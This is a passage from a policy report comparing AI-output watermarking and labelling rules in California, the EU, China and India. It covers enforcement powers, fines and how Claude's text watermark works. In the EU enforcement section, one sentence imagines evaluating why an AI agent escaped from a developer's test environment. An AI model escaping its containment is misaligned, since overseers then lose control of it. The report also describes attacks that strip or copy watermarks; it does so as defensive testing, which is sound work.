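The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct that trade, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that discriminates against companies from other states is nearly always invalid. Courts can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike under the *Pike* test, if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

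xAI made both a *Pike* argument and a broader one against the Colorado AI law that the state has since replaced. As National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes, the company objected that the law would apply to any system affecting a single Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. The Justice Department's task force on state AI laws may bring similar cases, because its targets include laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

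California's Act is open to the same objection. Once a system is accessible in the state, the duty to mark output applies to any image it makes, so on a literal reading a picture that one Texan makes for another must carry California's mark. A provider could try to mark only Californians' output, but most would find it simpler to mark everything.

The Supreme Court greatly weakened this objection in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban and refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere.

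A large provider probably would not win under the *Pike* test either. The Act treats Californian and outside companies alike, and the largest providers already mark their images and face similar duties in Europe. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of a European working group on marking, who described the two sets of rules as aligned. A small developer that SB 1000 brought under the Act would have a stronger argument about costs, although it can use another company's verification tool. The argument would also be stronger if another state required a mark incompatible with California's.

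### The attempt to displace the Act in Congress

Congress could settle these questions by overriding the Act. The sponsors of a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, said it would override part of SB 942. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, would leave state watermark laws in place. The House Science Committee's version of Foushee's bill contains no marking duty that could conflict with California's. California has since rewritten SB 942, so a new federal attempt would have to target different provisions from those in force when the sponsors wrote their draft.

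## Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 covers text as well as images, audio and video, so it applies to chatbots' written answers, which California's rules do not cover. Regulators can demand documents, order a company to give them access to its systems, and fine the largest developers hundreds of millions of euros. The Act sets out the marking duty in only three sentences. Nearly all the detail comes from a voluntary code and non-binding guidelines, so a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what the duty requires.

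### Marking and detection

Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generative system to mark the system's output in a machine-readable format and to make the output detectable as artificial. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that providers must meet both obligations, and that every marking technique needs a detector available to the people who may come across the content.

Article 50(5) also requires that people receive this information clearly and no later than their first exposure to the content. Read literally, that would mean informing viewers by the time they first see a picture. The Commission interprets "first exposure" much more narrowly, as the moment when a person who wants to check the content opens the detector. A provider can therefore comply even if people who never check learn nothing. This interpretation sensibly keeps machine-readable marks separate from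 the visible labels that deployers must put on deepfakes, but it stretches the Act's wording, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

The Commission also leaves a good deal of AI output outside the marking duty:

- source code, including the comments in it
- very short outputs, such as single words, labels and image captions
- an AI agent's web requests and intermediate reasoning, and messages that only machines read
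- intermediate material in film, game or advertising production, as long as the final version carries marks
- strictly technical business material that only a fixed group of staff will see

The Act exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter what the user put in. The Commission counts spellchecking, noise reduction and translation as exempt. Summaries, face replacements and paraphrases that change a text's style and meaning need marks. Translation is exempt even though every word of a machine-translated article comes from the machine, so an enforcer who finds a long unmarked text from a known chatbot also has to rule out that it is a translation.

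In the Commission's view, a mark should show how the content was made and should not involve processing information about who created it. California's Act requires a unique identifier in every mark, so a provider that wants one mark for both markets would be wise to use identifiers that cannot be traced to a user.

### Four criteria and one qualifier

The provider's technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The European Commission defines the four words as follows:

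- **Effective:** the detector finds the provider's marks, and people can use the result to tell the system's output from other content.
- **Reliable:** the detector accurately separates that output from other content under normal conditions, across everything the system produces.
- **Robust:** it still does so after common alterations and under deliberate attack.
- **Interoperable:** marks and detectors from different companies work together, so that a person can find a mark whichever technique the provider used.

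The provider's techniques have to meet these criteria in combination, so metadata can provide most of the interoperability and a watermark most of the robustness. Combined techniques still do not meet all four criteria. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, states that no technical solution currently does. Many disputes will therefore depend on the qualifier "as far as this is technically feasible".

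The Commission considers a technique feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology in the kind of system concerned. Providers do not have to use techniques that are still under development or not on the market. Feasibility does not depend on the individual company's resources, so a two-person start-up cannot claim that lacking a watermarking engineer makes a technique infeasible.

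The Act also lets providers take cost into account. The Commission accepts this argument only in narrow cases where the expense is out of proportion to a marginal gain for the public, regardless of the company's budget. For example, a car's navigation system may rely on metadata alone if technical measures stop its output from leaving the car.

Providers must also follow the generally acknowledged state of the art, which means accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental research. The standard changes as practice improves, so a watermark that complies today could fail to comply in two years even if the Act stays the same. Google's and OpenAI's practices will probably become evidence of what smaller companies should do.

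### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, endorsed that assessment the next day. The Commission lists 95 signatories for the section on providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

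The Code's two layers of marking are metadata and a watermark. The provider signs and time-stamps the metadata, which records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Text inside a PDF, a Word document or a web page counts as "containerised" and needs both layers, because the container can hold metadata. Free-form text, such as an answer that a user copies from a chat window, needs only the watermark.

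The Code exempts very short text from watermarking but expects a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words. Many product reviews, social media posts and short emails can therefore circulate unmarked. Above that length, the Code accepts that detection may be less reliable than for very long text.

For the same reason, a signatory may for now restrict its detector for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. An ordinary reader may therefore have no way to check whether a chatbot wrote an anonymous letter.

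#### The tests that providers run

A signatory must test its marks and detector before it puts a system on the market, and regularly afterwards. To measure reliability, it runs the detector on its own marked output and on other content, and counts the errors. As far as possible, it must test on data it did not use to develop the system. It must also report how accuracy varies with the length, size, diversity and meaning of the content.

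It then measures the errors again on altered content. The European Commission's Code names three groups of ordinary alterations:

- changes that leave the content in its place, such as compression, added noise, screenshots and swapping words for synonyms
- changes that shift or rearrange it, such as cropping, rotation, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back
- a trip through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a picture, or filming a screen

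Finally, the company has to assess deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove a mark or to copy one onto other content. A copied mark could make a genuine photograph look AI-made.

The Code sets no minimum score. Until common benchmarks emerge, each company uses its own tests and industry practice, so two companies could both report a 1 percent error rate even if one tested on pictures with trimmed edges and the other on pictures cut in half. Effectiveness has no numerical measure because it depends on whether people understand the results. To compare providers, an authority will have to run the same test on all of them, which it can do because signatories promise it unlimited use of their detectors.

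#### Signed results

Anyone who submits a file to a signatory's detector can download the result in a digitally signed form. The download must include at least the time, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the file, which is a short code that software computes from the file's contents. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, so nobody can pass off the result as belonging to another file.

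A signed result can be useful evidence even when the detector finds no mark. Suppose a researcher records herself generating an image, submits the unaltered file to the provider's detector, and receives a signed report that it carries no mark. The provider can hardly dispute its own detector's report. She still has to prove that the image came from that provider, which her recording or the provider's logs could show.

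Signatories also have to keep old marks readable. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must recognise content that the company marked earlier. If the company closes down without a replacement, it must hand its detector to the authorities.

#### One query for many watermarks

Metadata already has open standards, so one program can read the records of many companies. Watermarks do not, and IPTC points out that someone checking a file currently has to try each company's system in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this in at least one of these ways:

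1. A common interface sends a query to the relevant companies' detectors and returns answers that any checking tool can interpret.
2. A publicly readable signpost in the content tells software which detector to use.
3. A group of signatories runs a shared detector that any other signatory may join.
4. The company finds another solution that works comparably well.

The signpost saves the most work, but an attacker can also use it to find out whose watermark to defeat. The Code therefore requires safeguards against misuse and forbids solutions that weaken the other watermarks. None of the four options helps with pictures that were never marked.

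### The amending regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amends the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply.

The extension gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August four extra months to comply with the marking duty. It covered nothing else in Article 50, so from August a chatbot launched in 2024 had to tell users that they were talking to a machine, even if its text carried no watermark until December. Providers do not have to retroactively mark output generated before 2 August.

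The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve codes like this one through an implementing act, a binding decision that applies EU law. The Commission now only assesses whether following the code is adequate to ensure compliance, though it may still impose common rules by implementing act if it finds the code inadequate. The legislators explained in the regulation's preamble that these codes have limited legal effect and do not create a "presumption of conformity". Under EU product law, a company that follows certain official standards benefits from such a presumption, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut it.

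A new ban also took effect on 2 December, the day the extra time ended. It covers systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children, if the provider intended that use or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. A provider that breaches this ban cannot fix the breach by watermarking the images.

### The guidelines

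The Commission approved its guidelines on 20 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A national court could disagree with the Commission's view of translation or "first exposure" and refer the question to the Court of Justice. In the meantime, the guidelines matter a great deal in practice because the Commission wrote them partly for the authorities that will enforce Article 50.

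They are out of date in one footnote, which gives the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises AI, a narrower role than the amended Act does. Where the two differ, the Act prevails.

### Who enforces against whom

The original Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over any system whose provider had also developed the general-purpose model behind it. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office exclusively competent for these systems and extends that competence to systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group and to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. This applies whether or not the model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that triggers the strictest rules for models.

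National market surveillance authorities handle most other cases. They work within the EU's system for policing products, so chatbots fall under the same framework as household appliances.

| Possible breach | Enforcer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI leaves ChatGPT's images unmarked | AI Office, because OpenAI develops both the model and the system |
| A start-up sells an unmarked design tool under its own brand, using another company's model | National authority |
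| A generator that forms part of Instagram produces unmarked pictures | AI Office, because Instagram is a very large platform |
| An advertising agency publishes a deepfake without a visible label | National authority |
| An EU institution breaks the rules | European Data Protection Supervisor |

National authorities remain responsible for systems that manage critical infrastructure, some products covered by other EU safety laws, and certain systems for police, courts and banks, even if one company made both the system and the model.

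A single image can involve two enforcers. If an advertising agency publishes an unmarked, unlabelled deepfake made with ChatGPT, the AI Office would deal with OpenAI and a national authority would deal with the agency. Anyone, not only a victim, may complain to an authority.

A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the rules can ask the Office to act. It must name the company, describe the facts and give sufficient reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office then has at most four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. The national authority cannot take over the case itself.

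### What the enforcers can demand

The European Union spelled out the AI Office's investigative powers in new articles of the Act. The Office can:

- ask for information, either by a simple request that the company may decline or by a decision that it must obey
- order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain how it works
- order it to keep data and documents that might be evidence
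- enter its premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it
- appoint outside experts and auditors, including staff of national authorities

The AI Office also has the general powers that national authorities hold under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, including the power to obtain samples under a cover identity. For an image generator, an inspector would presumably open an ordinary account and generate pictures, so the company could not supply a specially prepared version.

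Together these powers could produce much of the evidence that outside testing misses. Suppose the AI Office generates 2,000 images through several of a company's products and finds that those from one business service are unmarked. The Office could order the company to preserve its logs, demand a list of every product that skips marking, and question the engineers responsible. A researcher with a free account might notice the missing marks but could not learn how long the problem had existed or whether anyone had approved it.

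The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* mentions access to training data and source code in its general description of national authorities. The Act provides that access for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so an authority could not rely on it for an ordinary image generator.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documentation about a model and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model through its programming interface or source code. Such an evaluation could help explain why an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment, for example, but it is less useful for Article 50, where the question is whether finished products mark their output.

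### Fines

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and in 2026 the European Union extended that treatment to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

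The authority sets the fine by weighing the seriousness and duration of the breach, whether it was deliberate, and how far the company cooperated. The Act does not multiply the maximum by the number of unmarked images, which avoids the counting problem in California. A month-long breach could cost a large developer far more than the $1.825 million that California would probably charge for a year-long one.

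The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection, ignores a binding request or fails to correct a breach. The limit is 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the developer in this example. Giving the Office false information is a separate offence. If the Office finds a breach, it can make the company pay for the investigation.

Many cases may end without a fine. Before deciding against a company, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings, and the company can offer commitments. The Office can make those commitments binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them. This would suit a marking dispute in which the company agreed to start marking a product's output by a fixed date.

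### Why staying out of the Code means more questions

The European Commission says that it and the national authorities will focus on whether signatories of the Code have carried out the measures they accepted. The authorities already know from the Code which measures those are and which test records should exist.

A company that has not signed the Code may comply in another way, but the Commission expects it to explain why its measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code point by point. Because authorities will know less about such a company, it may receive more requests for information and for access to its systems. A signatory that opts out of part of the Code loses the benefit of signing for that part.

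An authority has to find out what the company does, so these extra questions are not a penalty for refusing to sign. But the gap analysis makes the voluntary Code a reference point even for companies that rejected it. A company that uses only metadata to mark its pictures, for example, will have to explain why it needs no watermark when 95 signatories accepted a Code that normally calls for one.

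The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that signing the Code is not a safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate a signatory's conduct. The Commission advertises the Code as a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance, which sounds stronger than the limited legal effect that Parliament and Council described. A signatory can reasonably expect a more predictable investigation and perhaps a smaller fine, since authorities may count its work under the Code in its favour.

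### National authorities and the first cases

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's public list gave a single point of contact for only 8 of the 27 countries. Of the eight bodies on the European Commission's list, five had a final designation:

- Cyprus: the Commissioner of Communications
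- Ireland: the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment
- Italy: the National Cybersecurity Agency
- Latvia: the Consumer Rights Protection Centre
- Lithuania: the Communications Regulatory Authority

Luxembourg had provisionally chosen its data protection commission, Slovenia its communications agency, and Spain a new agency specifically for AI. Several countries were able to choose their counterpart of the FCC because the AI Act gives them the legal authority that the FCC lacks.

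By 17 June, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to approve the private bodies that certify high-risk systems, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had made partial progress, for example with a draft law, and six had designated neither. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much higher figure because it mostly describes the bodies that enforce other parts of the Act. It adds that a German draft law would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, the country's main authority.

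These delays matter less for frontier developers than for everyone else, because the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether or not Germany has finished its law. National authorities handle complaints about cases such as a local advertising agency's unlabelled deepfake, and in some countries those authorities may not be fully set up yet.

Enforcers have had little time to act on missing marks. By 5 December 2026, the marking duty had applied for only three days to systems on the market before August. Any case about those systems must concern output from 2 December onwards, while systems launched after 2 August had to mark their output from the start. The AI Office does not have to announce its first requests for information, but it must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including the company's name and any penalty. For a continuing breach, the AI Office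 has five years to act from the date the breach ends.

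## China's and India's labelling rules

By December 2026, China's labelling rules had been in force for 15 months and India's for nine. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads enforcement in China, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote India's rules. Unlike the FCC, both bodies have power over online services. Both use it to make a limited number of platforms and AI companies check what everyone else makes and uploads.

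### What Chinese generators must add

Four bodies jointly issued China's Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) lists them as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the labelling methods. The Measures and the standard both took effect on 1 September 2025.

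China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA's English translation, 2025) cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. A service whose output could mislead the public, such as a chatbot or a voice cloner, must add a visible label. For example, video needs a label on its opening screen or around the player, and text needs one at the start, middle or end, or beside it. Files that users download must also contain the label.

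Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, described two of the less intrusive label designs in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, modelled on the TM sign, and audio can carry the letters "AI" in Morse code (short, long, short, short).

Every file also needs a hidden label in its metadata, with three kinds of information:

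- the content's attributes, meaning that AI generated or synthesised it
- the provider's name or code
- a reference number for the content

The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them because, according to Yu, many small and medium-sized platforms lack the technical ability to handle them. As a result, a screenshot destroys the only compulsory hidden mark and leaves the visible label. California has dropped that label, and the EU's Code leaves it optional for providers.

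Users, such as film editors, can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the hidden label stays in the file. The provider may agree once its service agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling, and it must keep the logs for at least six months.

China's rules, unlike the EU's, also apply to private individuals. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

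### Confirmed, declared and suspected content

A platform rarely knows for certain where an upload came from, so the Measures set the wording of its notice according to the strength of the evidence.

| What the platform has | How its notice must describe the content |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | Possibly AI-generated |
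| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata. To save costs, the rules require the file to keep this information only for the last platform that distributed it. An investigator might therefore find the generator and the latest platform but none of the platforms in between.

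Suppose someone makes a clip with Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, films the screen with a phone and posts the recording on Weibo without declaring that it is AI-generated. The recording won't contain the original clip's metadata. If Doubao's visible label is still in the picture, Weibo should find it and mark the clip as suspected AI content. If the user has cropped the label out, Weibo needs software that recognises AI video from the images alone.

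The third category is useful because detection software makes mistakes, and "suspected" does less damage to a genuine video than a statement that it is fake. But Yu writes that the system does not oblige platforms to detect AI content. On a strict reading, a platform that never runs a detector has nothing to label in this category, while a competitor that runs one takes on extra work. The CAC compensates by putting pressure on platforms. Douyin's *抖音关于落实《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》一周年工作成效的公告* (2026), a notice from TikTok's Chinese sister app on the first year of labelling, describes a set of detection models, prompts for uploaders who seem to have forgotten a declaration, and a complaint category for missing labels.

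### Filing and app stores

Before an app store lists an app, it has to ask whether the app provides generative AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling materials. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) reports that Huawei has added a labelling review. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that several phone makers' stores are rechecking apps they already list.

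Providers must also submit labelling materials when they file their algorithms or undergo a safety assessment. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that 1,112 generative AI services had completed filing with the CAC by 31 August 2026, and another 731 applications had registered. The CAC therefore has a list of companies to monitor and can read how each one plans to label its output. California's Attorney General has no such list, although the state's Act now covers even very small providers.

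### Enforcement since September 2025

The Measures contain no penalties of their own and refer to other laws instead. The CAC can warn or fine AI services that refuse to correct violations, remove them from app stores, or close them, according to its statement in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

The CAC published little about enforcement in 2025. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes an action in February 2026 as the first major one the CAC had disclosed under the mandate. The violations included invented stories and impersonations of public figures (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026). In March the CAC told platforms to make labelling a compulsory step in posting a short video (People's Daily Online, *China's cyberspace regulator tightens rules on short-form video content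 labeling*, 2026). Cases from May included unlabelled AI videos of dogs cooking and of primates protecting their young from crocodiles (ECNS, *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*, 2026).

| Announced in 2026 | Reported result | What the numbers cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 13,421 accounts, 543,000 items | AI content without proper labels, including fabrications and impersonation | TechNode |
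| March | 3,400 accounts, 600,000 labels added | Staged and fictional videos as well as AI | People's Daily Online |
| May | 98,000 accounts | Missing news sources, missing AI labels, unmarked staged scenes | ECNS |
| July | 26,000 accounts, 6 million items, 14,000 AI products | Unregistered models, weak filtering, data poisoning, poor labelling | Global Times |
| September | 49,000 accounts, 5.61 million items, 2,400 sites and apps | Disinformation, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | Xinhua |

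Only the February figures are mainly about labels, and they also include content that would have been illegal even with a label. The totals can't be added together because the campaigns may overlap.

In the clearest case against AI companies, the CAC found on 28 April that ByteDance's video editor Jianying, chat app Maoxiang and generator Jimeng AI had not labelled AI content effectively. It summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, without giving details (statement quoted in AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*). A commentary cited in UDN's *中整頓AI生成亂象 剪映、貓箱、即夢AI涉違規遭約談* called this the first time regulators had publicly named and punished companies under the labelling rule. Less than three months earlier, Yu had written that the main platforms had largely complied.

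### What the official figures leave out

Yu reported that in the first four months, services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion items, and platforms such as Douyin and Weibo put notices on more than 220 million. So companies in China can and do label content on a very large scale, but neither number is a compliance rate. Nobody has published how many AI items circulated without a label, or how many genuine videos were labelled by mistake. Comparing the two numbers doesn't reveal the compliance rate either, because most chatbot answers never reach a social network.

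Yu also cited a survey, taken a month after the rules took effect, in which 76.4 percent of respondents had noticed more labels and 60 percent found them useful. The national cybersecurity standards committee, which helped finalise the labelling standard, ran the survey through its secretariat. Douyin's anniversary notice describes its new features in detail but gives no counts.

Penalty counts are even harder to interpret, because a rise could mean more violations, a more thorough search or a broader definition of a violation. To measure compliance, researchers could post files of known origin on Chinese platforms and count how many receive notices, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did on Western platforms.

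### India's amendment

MeitY announced its rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) notes that this left very little time to comply. The rules amend the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which set the duties of intermediaries, the legal term for services that receive, store or transmit information for other people.

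India's labelling rules cover much less content than China's. They apply to "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual material that looks real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine, so a chatbot's essay is not covered. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Who Must Label AI-Generated Content In India?* (2026) explains that the definition includes material altered by computer, so a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software can qualify. Routine edits such as colour correction and noise reduction are exempt. According to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*, MeitY told the public that AI-assisted educational material and technical changes that misrepresent nothing are also exempt.

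In India, intermediaries that offer tools for making AI-generated content must label it prominently and, where feasible, attach permanent metadata or a unique identifier. They may not let users remove either. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover 10 percent of the image, but MeitY dropped this after consultation.

Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* summarises three further duties for the largest social media platforms. These platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label synthetic content. The duty to verify goes further than China's rules, which let a platform rely on the uploader's declaration.

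In India, labelling unlawful content does not make it lawful. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to comply with a removal order from a court or the government. For certain complaints, including those about intimate images and impersonation, the limit has fallen from 24 hours to two, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026).

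### The sanction: losing safe harbour

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act gives intermediaries a "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what their users post if they meet certain standards of care. The labelling duties are now among those standards. A platform that ignores them can lose the protection and face court action over a user's deepfake.

Unlike a fine, this has no fixed size, and its cost arises only when somebody sues or prosecutes over a particular post. A platform with hundreds of millions of Indian users cannot estimate that cost, so it has good reason to be careful.

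The government can also pressure a company by questioning its status. In September 2026 government sources argued that Meta should count as a "service provider" because its algorithms decide what people see. Mondaq's *Is Meta Still Just An Intermediary?* (2026) points out that the Act has no such category of liability.

The threat of losing safe harbour works less well against AI developers. Safe harbour protects a company from liability for other people's content, and an image its model generates on request may count as the company's own. In July the government told Parliament that whether a chatbot is an intermediary depends on what it does (ANI, *AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026). If a court decided that an image generator was not an intermediary, its developer would have no labelling duties under these rules and no safe harbour to lose, but could still be liable for the output under other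 laws.

When MeitY published its draft, WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works with video, also pointed out that the ministry was regulating AI through rules designed for platforms. Those rules are valid only within the limits of the Act of 2000. The FCC's broadcast flag failed because the agency had gone beyond its statute.

### Enforcement through gatekeepers

Regulators in both countries concentrate on companies that need something from the state. A Chinese AI service needs its filing and a place in the app stores, and an Indian platform needs safe harbour. Neither regulator has to find the person who posted an unlabelled clip, because the platform can ask the uploader whether it is AI-generated, check the file and add the label itself. The FCC's robocall database relies on telephone companies in a similar way.

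Platforms do a large share of the enforcement. Douyin acted against 507,000 accounts in one month this autumn under its general account rules, during a crackdown on AI marketing spam, according to IT之家's *抖音整治 AI 恶意营销号，近一月处置违规账号 50.7 万个*. That is about ten times the number of accounts in the CAC's September total for the whole country.

Gatekeepers can also reach content that a rule for providers would not cover. If someone generates a picture with an open-weight model at home, removes every mark and posts it on Weibo, no AI company has broken a rule, but Weibo can still label it as suspected AI-generated content. This method fails when content bypasses the gatekeepers, for instance when people send files directly to each other or use Chinese open-weight models abroad.

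The main weakness of China's and India's labelling rules is that they encourage platforms to remove too many posts. A platform can lose its legal protection or be summoned by the regulator if it misses a fake, but wrongly removing a post usually does no more than annoy one user.

### Free speech and tracing

India's amendment also obliges large platforms to find and block exact copies of material they have already removed on official orders. Under earlier rules, they only had to try. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automatic detection of identical copies.

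The youth wing of the opposition Congress party disputes this. It told the Delhi High Court that Meta had blocked birthday greetings and wedding invitations whose only common feature was the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader. The legal news site LiveLaw has brought its own case after Instagram blocked two of its videos about Supreme Court proceedings within 15 minutes of upload, according to NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* (2026). The court will next hear both cases on 18 January 2027.

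These cases concern removals, and a mistaken label does less harm than a blocked post, but the same companies handle both labelling and removal under the same threat. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* explains that the amendment also lets platforms keep their safe harbour when they remove content under the rules. This makes removal the safer choice for platforms in doubtful cases.

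*MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials defend the three-hour deadline by arguing that the previous 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. That argument is strong for fake intimate images but weaker for political speech, where a post removed by mistake may stay down until the story is no longer news. The rules call for human oversight of automated tools, but that is hard to provide in three hours. When Instagram blocked two posts on Gandhi's account in May, ministry sources denied any involvement and blamed Meta's systems, while Meta's executives later insisted that the company was following Indian law. Users in that position cannot tell whose decision to challenge.

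In China, the CAC's campaigns against AI content also target opinions. A February 2026 campaign targeted mass-produced AI "digital swill" and posts that favour staying unmarried or childless, according to HK01's *網信辦春節整頓網路 禁鼓吹不婚不育* (2026). In June the CAC penalised accounts for AI-made stories that it said had damaged the military's image, according to Jiang's *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (2026). The first of the September cases involved accounts that used AI to rework classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, which the CAC faulted for vulgar plots, not missing labels.

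The metadata also makes it easier to trace users. As in California, it does not have to name the user, but a provider's logs could link the two. The risk to anonymous critics is greater in China because services there must verify their users' identities. A request for an unlabelled copy also stays on record for at least six months.

Chinese officials present traceability as an advantage. Yu wrote that the system shows who generated a piece of content, which helps against fraud and false news. In Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, an official of the police ministry's research institute defends labelling as an international norm and cites the EU's AI Act. The comparison is fair on marking, but the European Commission does not want marks to identify authors.

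## Testing marked output from outside: Claude's text watermark and audits of platforms

China's regulator has published how many items carry a label, but not how many lack one. Researchers elsewhere have started to measure what companies miss. Some generate text and check whether a detector can find the watermark. Others post AI-made files on social networks, or collect existing posts, and count the labels. Text watermarks are harder to test than platform labels because the company that marks the text also holds the key needed to detect the mark.

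### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from several candidates with different probabilities. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Normally a random number determines the choice. Claude's watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. The sentence looks ordinary to a reader, but anyone who has the key can repeat the computation and check whether the words match it.

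The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses in Gemini. It holds a small tournament between candidate words. Delbianco and colleagues simulated the simplest form, which has one round:

1. The model draws two candidate tokens from its usual probabilities.
2. A function of the key, the four preceding tokens and the candidate gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. Without the key, the result looks like a coin toss.
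3. The candidate with the higher number goes into the text. If they tie, the key decides.

The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes the number for every token in a passage and takes the average.

Text without this watermark averages about 0.5. Marked text averages more because each winning word is the higher-scoring of two candidates. If the candidates are different words, there is a three in four chance that at least one scored 1, but if the model draws the same word twice, the chance stays at one in two. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50 percent. The model then draws two different words half the time, so the expected score is 0.625, which is 0.125 above unmarked text. If only one word is possible, the excess is zero. Further rounds strengthen the signal, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many Claude uses.

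The watermark is weak wherever Claude has little choice of words. Code often has to be exact, and Anthropic says it generally carries less of the mark than other text. If Claude corrects only the grammar in a person's letter, only the corrected words can carry the mark. A translation can carry more of it because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. That is right for translation, but light proofreading will usually leave too little signal to find.

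### How long a passage has to be

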